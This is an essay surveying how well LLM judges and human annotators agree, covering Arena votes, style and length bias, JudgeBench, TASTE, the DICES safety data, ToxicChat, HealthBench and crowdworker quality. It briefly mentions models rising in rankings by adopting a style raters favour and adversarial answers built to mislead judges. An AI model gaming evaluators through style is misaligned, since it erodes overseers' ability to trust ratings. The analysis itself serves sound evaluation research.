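Arena has far more votes, but they are spread over far more pairs of models. The set of 55,000 covers 64 models, which form 2,016 pairs with an average of 27 votes each. With 27 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about 19 percentage points, so the votes on most pairs are weak evidence by themselves. The ranking relies on the assumption that one score per model predicts all of its results. This can't be quite right if one model is better at code and another at poetry, because the winner then depends on what visitors ask.

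*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* found that arbitrary votes can also change models' places on the leaderboard, and that Arena's filters were better suited to catching bots than to catching people who vote without reading.

The formula does not account for ties. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. If "both are bad" judgments have already been converted to ties, this treats two useless answers the same as two excellent ones.

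### Length and style

A vote doesn't show why an answer won, so a model can rise in the ranking by writing in a way that people like. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained a numbered list by repeating the list's items in other words. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two. This shows a bias toward length in older LLM judges, but the researchers did not run the test on human voters.

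Zheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, on about 3,000 good conversations. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, but its MT-Bench score, graded by GPT-4, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. They conclude that a little training can teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly. That seems right, though some of the gain must come from better answers, because a base model often doesn't answer the question at all.

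Some evidence suggests that human raters favor longer text. In the RoSE data on summaries, crowdworkers' ratings increased strongly with length. *Does Style Matter?*, a 2024 analysis of Arena by the platform's researchers, found that longer answers won more often and that headings, lists and bold type had smaller effects.

The analysis also offers a reply to the objection, which is that one can estimate the effect of style and subtract it. In a simple version for length, the log of the odds that A beats B becomes

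$$s_A - s_B + \beta\,\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers. The lengths vary from prompt to prompt even for the same two models, so the votes show how much length helps, and this determines $\beta$.

Suppose A's answers are always twice as long as B's and win 60% of the votes. The log odds of A winning are then 0.41, and the length term is $\beta/3$. If $\beta$, estimated from votes on other pairs of models, is 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of the 0.41. With answers of equal length, A would be expected to win 53% of the votes.

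When the platform's researchers applied a correction of this kind to Arena, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction is useful, but it doesn't show how much of a model's success comes from style alone. A longer answer may win because it contains more of what the visitor needed, and the correction removes that advantage too. It also covers only features that a program can count, such as headings, and flattery is harder to count. Showing voters padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would be a more direct test.

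### Pairs with a correct choice

Researchers can also keep style out of the labels by building pairs in which they know in advance why one answer is better. LLMBar, one of the datasets in JUDGE-BENCH, has 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In an invented example, the instruction is to name three French rivers and nothing else. One answer is "Loire, Seine, Rhône", and the other is a charming paragraph about the Loire valley. Many people might enjoy the paragraph more, but only the list follows the instruction.

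Pairs like this resemble those in the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong answer is meant to mislead a careless judge. GPT-4o did much better on the natural part, where the wrong answers weren't written to mislead. The natural part is probably closer to ordinary use, while the adversarial part is closer to what happens once developers train a model to get high ratings from the judge.

For HelpSteer3, which Nvidia released in 2025, annotators compared two answers and gave reasons for their preference. The dataset has more than 40,000 comparisons, covering general requests, science, programming and several languages besides English. If an evaluator disagrees with the annotators, a developer can look up whether the annotators objected to a factual error or to the layout. Still, people don't always know why they prefer something, and an annotator who simply liked the longer answer may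 write that it was "more thorough".

Which dataset is more useful depends on the evaluator's job. Agreement with LLMBar shows that a judge can tell whether an answer follows the instruction. It doesn't show whether the judge can choose well between two answers that both follow it, which HelpSteer3 can help test.

### Labels from an answer key

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowdworkers under time pressure can't reliably check a complicated proof or program, and may choose the longer or more plausible-sounding answer. They propose that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider its style. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", a judge should prefer "Barcelona" to "1+1=2" because it at least tries to answer the question, and should prefer "Madrid" to a well-written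 paragraph about Barcelona because "Madrid" is correct.

Tan and colleagues' dataset, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH, has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. The questions come from existing tests with answer keys or, for programming, automatic checks. GPT-4o answered each question several times. Tan and colleagues kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and for each they paired a right answer with a wrong one.

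Since the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, and a judge can't pick the correct one by recognizing which came from a better model or from itself. The method also selects questions that are hard to judge, on the theory that a model that can't answer a question consistently will have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the pairs may be especially hard for GPT-4o and easier for models with different weaknesses.

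Some answers failed the automatic check against the answer key only because of their format, so a judge could have spotted the "wrong" answer without any reasoning. Tan and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o mini, check each answer regardless of format, and removed those on which it disagreed with the automatic check. But an answer that is right by accident, like the one about the train's speed, still counts as the better one.

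Each judge compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets credit for choosing the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues report that many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. The score expected from guessing depends on how consistent the judge is. A judge that guessed separately each time would get credit for only a quarter of the pairs, while one that picked an answer at random and kept it in both orders would get half. A score of 50% can therefore reflect some real ability in a judge whose choice often changes when the order is reversed.

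JudgeBench is no longer hard for the best judges. Tests by Norman and colleagues in 2026 showed that judges have improved far more at finding the correct answer than at predicting which answer a person will like.

### Choosing between research proposals

Some difficult judgments have no answer key, and experts are the only source of labels. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They did so because developers may eventually hand much of this research to AI systems, and a poor choice of project can waste months.

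Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as why defences that pass every test still fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other pair had the same preference only 53% of the time. Counting only scores that a researcher felt strongly confident about, the figure was 59% before the discussions and 68% after them.

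Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a discussion can easily fix. In 23%, they disagreed about how well a technique would work, and in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading won't resolve these last two kinds of disagreement.

The final dataset has 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues converted ratings into choices, taking each label from one confident researcher whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The estimate mostly compares one person's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

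The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. The models focused on how well a proposal answers the question, although the instructions told both them and the human researchers not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.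 The models therefore scored low partly because they didn't follow the scoring rules, and not only because they judged research poorly.

In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the comparison with humans is unfair because the researchers could discuss their scores and the models could not. One of the paper's authors conceded that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their scores. The author also argued that a reasoning model should be able to gain at least as much from its thinking time as from a staged debate. Of the models tested, however, only Fable 5 clearly improved with more thinking, from 48% to 60%.

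Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. I think this is the more serious problem, because ten minutes is hardly enough to form a considered opinion of a four-month project. A model that disagrees with the researchers could therefore be right, even when they agree with each other.

The only way to find out is to carry out the research. *TasteVal* (2026) takes its labels from experimental results instead of people's preferences, and the best model did better on it than the human experts. The two datasets cover different research, so they don't contradict each other. But experiments can settle only questions that someone can test now, and many proposals in AI safety are about systems that don't exist yet.

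## Judgments of safety and medical advice

Two careful annotators can disagree about whether a joke about religion is harmful, and no experiment can settle the question. Some safety datasets include every annotator's answer, while others include only one label per item, decided through discussion or by asking an expert.

### DICES and its hundred answers per conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) includes every annotator's answer. Its conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into saying something unsafe. Each conversation has at most five turns, and annotators judged the chatbot's last reply.

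The smaller part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, and 123 people in the United States each judged all of them. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They later removed 19 annotators for poor work, which left 104. The larger part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations. 173 people in the United States and India each judged some of them, and about 70 people judged each conversation.

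Annotators worked through a checklist on five topics:

| Topic | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Harmful content | Could directly help someone cause serious and immediate harm |
| Unfair bias | Incites hatred against a person or group |
| Misinformation | Contains theories that are demonstrably false or outdated |
| Political affiliation | Engages in a controversial topic or plays it down |
| Policy violations | Brings up polarizing topics, or promotes brands, celebrities or products |

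The checklist had 16 questions for DICES-350 and 24 for DICES-990. "Yes" meant unsafe and "No" meant safe, and annotators could also answer "Unsure".

The overall safety label is calculated from these answers. A single "Yes" makes the reply unsafe for that annotator, so a reply that praises a brand can get the same label as one that explains how to hurt somebody. A longer checklist also gives annotators more chances to make a mistake. If an annotator had a 2% chance of wrongly clicking "Yes" on each question, independently of the others, they would label 28% of harmless replies unsafe with 16 questions and 38% with 24.

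Language models usually get a shorter task than the human annotators did. *SimBench* (2025), which tests whether models can predict how people answer surveys, reduces the DICES-990 checklist to one question about whether the reply is "unsafe overall". Bavaresco and colleagues also used only the overall label in JUDGE-BENCH. Because "Yes" means unsafe, the labels could easily be reversed by accident, which may have happened in JUDGE-BENCH.

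Annotators agreed only weakly, with an alpha of 0.16 on DICES-350 and 0.14 on DICES-990. In DICES-350, just over 60% of the answers were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". With these shares, an alpha of 0.16 means two randomly chosen annotators agree on about 56% of the conversations, compared with 48% by chance.

One annotator's answer is a poor predictor of another's, but the large number of annotators makes up for this. By the standard formula for averages, three such annotators would have a reliability of about 0.36, and 104 have about 0.95. The share of people who call a reply unsafe is therefore reproducible, and researchers can test whether a judge predicts it.

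### Google's experts against the crowd

DICES-350 also has a label for each conversation from Google's own trust and safety staff. One expert assigned the label and a pool of five checked it. These experts write the guidelines for annotators, so their labels mostly show what company policy requires.

The experts and the crowd majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd majority said "safe", and the reverse happened in only 4%. If the experts called half of the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, the kappa between the two sets of labels is about 0.32.

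A judge that has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" and matches the experts on 90% of these conversations can match the crowd on at most 76%. Narayanan found the same kind of conflict between the two panels in SummEval, but the reason is easier to see here. High agreement with the experts supports using the judge to apply Google's policy of the time, while high agreement with the crowd supports using it to predict how most people in one American pool would react.

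### How much the groups differ

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with only 36% of the 25 White annotators.

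The researchers chose this example to make a point, and a handful of the 350 conversations would show a gap this wide by chance. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible here, but one conversation doesn't show how much groups differ in general.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked at all 350 conversations. They compared agreement within each group with agreement between its members and everyone else, using alpha for the first and a close relative of alpha for the second. These are the combinations of race and gender that stood out:

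| Group | Annotators | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |

Latine women, the most united group, agreed with one another only slightly more than annotators in general did. Asian women and White women agreed more with outsiders than with one another, so neither category seems to mark a shared view of safety. The groups are tiny, and after a correction for the number of groups tested, none of the figures for agreement within a group stayed significant, although the ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with outsiders did for White men.

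White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with two to one for the whole pool. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's higher agreement to this preference. This explanation is doubtful because alpha already corrects for how often a group uses each answer.

Homan and colleagues analyzed both parts of DICES with a statistical model and found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but clearer effects for combinations of the two. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to give an answer other than "safe". But letting the effect of race vary with gender, age, education and the stage of data collection raised the share of variation that these factors explained only from 28.1% to 29.7%.

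The evidence for differences between world regions is stronger. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts are. Each post has about 24 ratings, with at least three from each of eight regions. Alpha within a region ranged from 0.087 in the Chinese-influenced part of East Asia to 0.143 in North America, and several of the regional results remained significant after the correction. The North Americans' agreement with everyone else was 0.110. But people wrote these posts, so D3 can't be used to validate a judge of chatbot replies.

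### A reply that 55% call safe

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who gambles, and the chatbot jokes that gamblers never learn. Of 100 annotators, 55 call the reply safe and 45 call it unsafe. The majority label is "safe", just as it would be if all 100 had agreed. A judge scored against this label gets no credit for answering "unsafe", although 45 annotators gave the same answer.

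Suppose that 40 of the annotators have a gambler in the family and 60 do not:

| | Share who say "safe" | "Safe" answers, original pool | "Safe" answers, numbers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gambler in the family | 75% | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 |
| Gambler in the family | 25% | 10 of 40 | 15 of 60 |
| Total | | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

If the researchers had recruited 60 people with a gambler in the family instead of 40, the label would have been "unsafe" even though no one's judgment had changed. The label is even less stable with the usual panel of three, which would produce "unsafe" 43% of the time if drawn at random from the original pool.

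Prabhakaran and colleagues object that majority votes push minority views out of the data. Aroyo and colleagues similarly argue that differences between people's answers may be crucial to how well a chatbot works in the real world, and that nobody should assume these differences are a bias to remove. On this view, the 45 answers are information about the people who will use the chatbot.

However, a chatbot either sends a reply or doesn't, and the staff who run it need a rule they can apply consistently. Some of the 45 may also have misread the joke or clicked the wrong button. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from error. Homan and colleagues report that, when filtering annotators, the researchers treated unusually frequent disagreement with the others as one reason for suspicion. They inspected each suspected annotator's answers before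 removing anyone, but someone with rare and sincere opinions would still have come under suspicion.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a policy can be a rule about the share of people who object. A developer might block any reply that at least 30% of people call unsafe, which would block the joke about gamblers. A majority vote is the same kind of rule with the limit at 50%, and 50% is not obviously right for both a rude joke and instructions for making poison. A dataset that includes every rater's answer lets developers set the limit themselves.

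Voting is the wrong way to settle questions of fact, though. Even if 55% of people think two medicines are safe to combine, they may be wrong.

### ToxicChat judges what the user wrote

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They labelled only the user's first message and used discussion to agree on a single label. The chatbot's reply does not affect the label, so a toxic request counts as toxic even if the chatbot politely refuses it.

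Four researchers did the annotation. In a trial with 720 messages, they agreed 96.11% of the time. But only 7% of the messages were toxic, which inflates raw agreement. If the 96.11% is the average agreement between two annotators, their kappa was about 0.71.

After the trial, the researchers used an automatic filter to label the messages it scored as very unlikely to be toxic. In the trial, this rule had missed one of 48 toxic messages. Two people read each remaining message, and the team discussed every disagreement until it was resolved. The researchers then used GPT-4 to check the messages labelled harmless for toxic ones that people had missed. JUDGE-BENCH uses only the 5,654 messages that people labelled.

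These steps probably removed many mistakes, but the final labels don't show which messages were hard to decide, so they give no upper bound on a judge's performance. Using GPT-4 in the checking could also have biased the labels towards related models. GPT-4o had the highest kappa on ToxicChat among the main models in JUDGE-BENCH, but its lead was small (0.49 against 0.45 for the next two).

Its kappa of 0.49 is an average over two labels, toxicity and jailbreaks. The standard deviation that Bavaresco and colleagues report implies a kappa of about 0.74 on one label and about 0.24 on the other. The average is therefore of little use to a developer who needs to catch jailbreaks in particular.

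ToxicChat tests how well a model screens English messages from 2023 for toxicity. Scores on social media posts are a poor substitute for this test. Lin and colleagues trained the same small model on different data and tested it on ToxicChat. Its F1 score for toxic messages was 43% after training on a mix of older toxicity datasets and 72% after training on ToxicChat's own examples. In 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool found only 12% of the toxic messages.

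### Medical-safety and its one nurse

In *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, Abercrombie and Rieser (2022) used a professional annotator for medical questions. They took 1,417 questions from post titles on a Reddit medical advice forum and collected replies from Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant), the research chatbot DialoGPT and the forum's users. JUDGE-BENCH lists 3,701 question-reply pairs from this dataset.

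All of the expert labels come from one person, an advanced nurse practitioner in Scotland's public health service. The nurse graded how serious each question was and what kind of help each reply gave. Together, the two grades determine a risk level from 0 to IV:

| Question | No information | General information | Recommendation | Diagnosis or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | 0 | I | I | II |
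| Serious | 0 | I | II | III |
| Critical | 0 | II | III | IV |

Pairs with a non-medical question or an irrelevant reply get no level.

The grades record how far a reply intervenes, not whether its advice is right. "I bet you're fine" counts as a diagnosis. Telling someone with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance would apparently be level III, because it is a recommendation on a critical question, while "I don't know" would be level 0. Abercrombie and Rieser recognize that developers may want a system to give information in an emergency.

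An LLM judge that considers good emergency advice safe would therefore lose points. This may explain part of the near-zero kappas in JUDGE-BENCH, but the judges did just as badly at judging how serious the questions were.

Serious questions are also rare. Abercrombie and Rieser trained a classifier on the nurse's labels, with random Reddit posts added as non-medical examples. It graded the seriousness of 87% of the test questions correctly, but it never assigned the labels "serious" or "critical", so it missed all 90 such cases over five test runs, including one from a person who felt about to faint. Tests of a judge on this dataset should therefore report how many of the serious and critical questions it finds. Even that figure will be imprecise, because the whole dataset probably has only about 30 critical questions, judging by the test runs.

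Three crowdworkers also labelled each item in part of the data. Their combined labels agreed well with the nurse's on whether a question was medical (alpha 0.86) but less well on how serious it was (0.58).

For the replies, the reported alpha with the nurse rises from 0.32 for single crowdworkers to 0.79 for their combined label. This rise is too large to come from combining three answers, which would be expected to raise alpha only to about 0.38 given the crowdworkers' agreement with one another (0.59). The two figures were probably calculated differently, and they are weak evidence about whether a crowd can replace a nurse. It is also unknown how closely a second nurse would have agreed with the first.

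### HealthBench checks its grader against physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, shows how much medical professionals agree. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who have practised across 60 countries helped to build it. The dataset contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message that a model has to answer.

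For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for a good reply, such as facts to include or jargon to avoid. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 checks whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

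Suppose a user describes chest pain, and a reply earns 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for using plain language. A reply that meets the first and third criteria gets 12 of 17 points, or 71%. If the grader overlooks the advice about emergency care, the score falls to 12%. One wrong decision can change a score this much, so it matters how often the grader is wrong.

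OpenAI checked this with 34 consensus criteria. According to AiNews, a criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians who considered it found it appropriate there. *MeditronFO* (2026), which used the same data to test another grader, reports that the check covers 29,511 decisions about whether a reply meets a criterion, in 3,671 conversations. Two to five physicians made each decision independently of the grader.

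The measure is macro F1, the average of one F1 score for "met" and another for "not met". When two parties use "met" equally often, it has a simple relation to kappa:

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1 + \kappa}{2}$$

Physicians scored 0.672 against one another, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34. This agreement is modest for a task in which physicians had already selected the criteria and only had to judge whether a reply met them.

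GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* reports that the model ranked in the top half of the physicians in every theme. In *MeditronFO*, the open model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.698, slightly above the physicians' 0.672. These results don't make either model a better judge than a physician, just as GPT-4's results in MT-Bench don't make it a better judge than the voters.

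The check also leaves most of the benchmark untested, because it covers only the consensus criteria, not the thousands physicians wrote for particular conversations. Deciding whether a reply "recognizes an emergency" may be easier or harder than deciding whether it mentions a particular drug interaction.

Two graders can pass this check and still give quite different scores. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B scored the model gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and 11.6 points higher on its hardest part. The replies came from separate runs, but the researchers attribute the gap to the grader because their run used little reasoning yet scored higher than OpenAI's run, which used a lot. The gap also varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct it. The researchers therefore compare models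 only when the same grader scored them.

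## How the choice of annotators changes the labels

Changing the grader can shift a model's HealthBench score by several points, and changing the human annotators can also change a dataset's labels. Several experiments have measured the effect of annotators by giving the same texts to different people, or by changing how annotators were screened, trained or instructed.

### Crowdworkers and teachers on the same stories

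In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) compared crowdworkers with English teachers. They took 200 prompts from WritingPrompts, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, and cut the stories to at most 150 words. Three annotators rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Some crowdworkers saw only human stories, some only GPT-2's, and some both side by side. Three teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's.

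| Annotators | Stories by | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | People | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Crowd, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, side by side | People | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | People | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
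| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

(The ranges cover three groups of crowdworkers, hired on different days. One sentence in the paper gives the crowd's scores for human stories as its scores for GPT-2; the figures here are from the paper's results table.)

The teachers rated the human stories 1.28 points higher than GPT-2's for relevance. For crowdworkers who saw one story at a time, the difference was between 0.02 and 0.27, depending on the day. Anyone relying on their ratings might have concluded that GPT-2's stories were nearly as relevant as the human ones. When crowdworkers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, the difference rose to 0.79.

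Expertise may not explain all of the teachers' advantage. They had read 200 human stories before they reached GPT-2's, while the crowdworkers in the one-story tasks saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most crowdworkers rated only one or two. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had three other teachers rate human and GPT-2 stories in random order. These teachers also preferred the human stories, except on grammar, where the preference was unclear. The order of the stories was therefore not the reason for the preference, but these teachers, like the first group, could compare both kinds.

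Inter-annotator agreement would not have shown which group to trust. On the coherence of the human-written stories, the teachers had an alpha of 0.14, the same as one of the crowd groups. Each alpha measures agreement within one kind of story, so it does not reflect the large difference between the two kinds.

### Screening

Karpinska and colleagues also tested the usual ways of screening crowdworkers. Requiring a 90% approval rate, with or without a minimum of 1,000 approved tasks, barely changed the ratings of the human stories. This is to be expected, because people who post tasks rarely reject work. The paper cites an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%.

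Location mattered more. Workers from countries where English is not the main language rated the human stories 3.45 for coherence on average. The three groups from English-speaking countries, who otherwise met the same requirements, averaged 3.92 to 4.11.

Even the strictest screening did not produce consistent results. One of those three groups had an alpha of about zero on all four qualities, and many of its members probably weren't reading the stories. The platform's recorded times hide this because workers accept several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. One worker's recorded average was 360 seconds per story, but the true median was 13 seconds. The teachers took about 70 seconds for a human-written story.

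Removing everyone with a median time below 40 seconds cut an average of 42% of the ratings across the researchers' experiments. In the group with no agreement, the average coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Screening people by how they do the task therefore seems better than screening them by their past record. The German study of forum summaries screened crowdworkers with a task test and a minimum time, and their ratings came close to the experts'.

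### Training

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowdworkers whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. The texts were stories, local news or recipes, and the machine was GPT-2 for half of the workers and GPT-3 for the other half. Another 1,170 workers did the GPT-3 task after a short training in one of three forms:

- Written instructions told them to look for repetition and factual errors and warned that grammar and style could mislead.
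- Practice examples had them judge three texts and then showed the right answers with explanations.
- Practice pairs showed a human text and a machine text with the same opening.

| Texts | GPT-2, no training | GPT-3, no training | GPT-3, instructions | GPT-3, examples | GPT-3, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 50% | 57% | 56% |
| News | 57% | 51% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 51% |
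| All | 58% | 50% | 52% | 55% | 53% |

Untrained workers did no better than guessing, which would give 50% accuracy, at telling GPT-3's texts from human ones. Only the practice examples significantly improved overall accuracy, but they had no significant effect on any single kind of text.

The workers also explained their answers, and the researchers sorted the reasons in 150 of these explanations. Of the untrained workers' reasons, 47% were about form, such as spelling or style, and 25% were about content. The rest were about what machines can or can't do. One worker thought that a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wants to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story. Workers also used the same feature, such as spelling mistakes, both as evidence that a person wrote the text and as evidence that a machine did.

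After annotators saw the practice examples, the share of their reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%. Training changed what they paid attention to much more than how often they were right. Attention may matter more for a dataset of quality judgments, because an annotator who mostly notices spelling will overlook an invented fact in a well-written summary. Annotators who can't identify the author may still judge quality well, since GPT-3's texts may have been as good as the human ones.

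### Confident wording and missed errors

Annotators who look for errors can still miss them if the text sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models answer the same kinds of requests in different tones. A hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained certain kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals:

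| Tone | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Conflicts with the request, crowd | Conflicts with the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd reported factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages seem to be based on only 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the higher error rate they found in assertive answers may be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Still, the crowd reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, and the researchers' figures provide no evidence that there were fewer.

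Attention checks would not have solved this problem, because nearly all the annotators were already reading the answers. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, some answers had been written for a different request, and annotators rated these below the answer next to them more than 97% of the time. But checking a fact takes a separate search. The instructions asked for one, and many annotators probably skipped it.

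When annotators are fooled by the tone of a false statement, an LLM judge that catches the error scores worse against their labels than one that is fooled too. The same problem arises with the translation errors that WMT's annotators missed.

### Guidelines, discussion and pay

Hosking and colleagues also found that a checklist changes overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten kinds of error before rating it from 1 to 5, and another group rated the same answers by their own criteria. The checklist group's ratings followed the errors more closely. The checklist also reversed the order of two models, though the differences were small. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 without it, but MPT, which made fewer errors of most kinds, led by 3.77 to 3.66 with it.

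Discussion can correct careless ratings. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers re-rate 60 cases on which they had strongly disagreed, without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own previous rating. The teachers then discussed the cases still in dispute and reached a consensus on 80%. The remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness, which more discussion is unlikely to remove. In SummEval, a second round of rating also brought the experts' scores much closer together, though this may be partly because the experts conformed to one another.

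The effect of pay is less clear, because none of these experiments varied pay alone. Clark and colleagues paid $1.75 instead of $1.25 for the task with practice examples, but only because it required more reading. The story experiments show that better annotators need not cost much more. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers, $187.50 with the teachers and $262.50 with certified teachers from a freelance website, whose ratings were similar to those of the other teachers.

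### Annotators who use language models

Some crowdworkers now use a language model to do their work. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish older human summaries from ChatGPT's, and it labelled 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, depending on the cut-off.

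*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study run on Prolific the following month, estimated that about a third of 168 summaries were machine-written. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% with no precautions and 16% when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking workers afterwards is not enough, because only 11 of the 31 whose speed or pasted text showed they had used a language model admitted it.

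More recent evidence suggests the problem persists but varies by platform. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed language-model use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed it. In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, workers on Mechanical Turk reported using AI much more often than those on Prolific or Clickworker.

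Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of AI agents filling in surveys on most platforms. The exception was Mechanical Turk, where 16% of the data looked automated, probably because of older scripted bots. But these results are weak evidence about people who paste a chatbot's answer into the form themselves. The problem also occurs outside crowdsourcing sites. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors hired to help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

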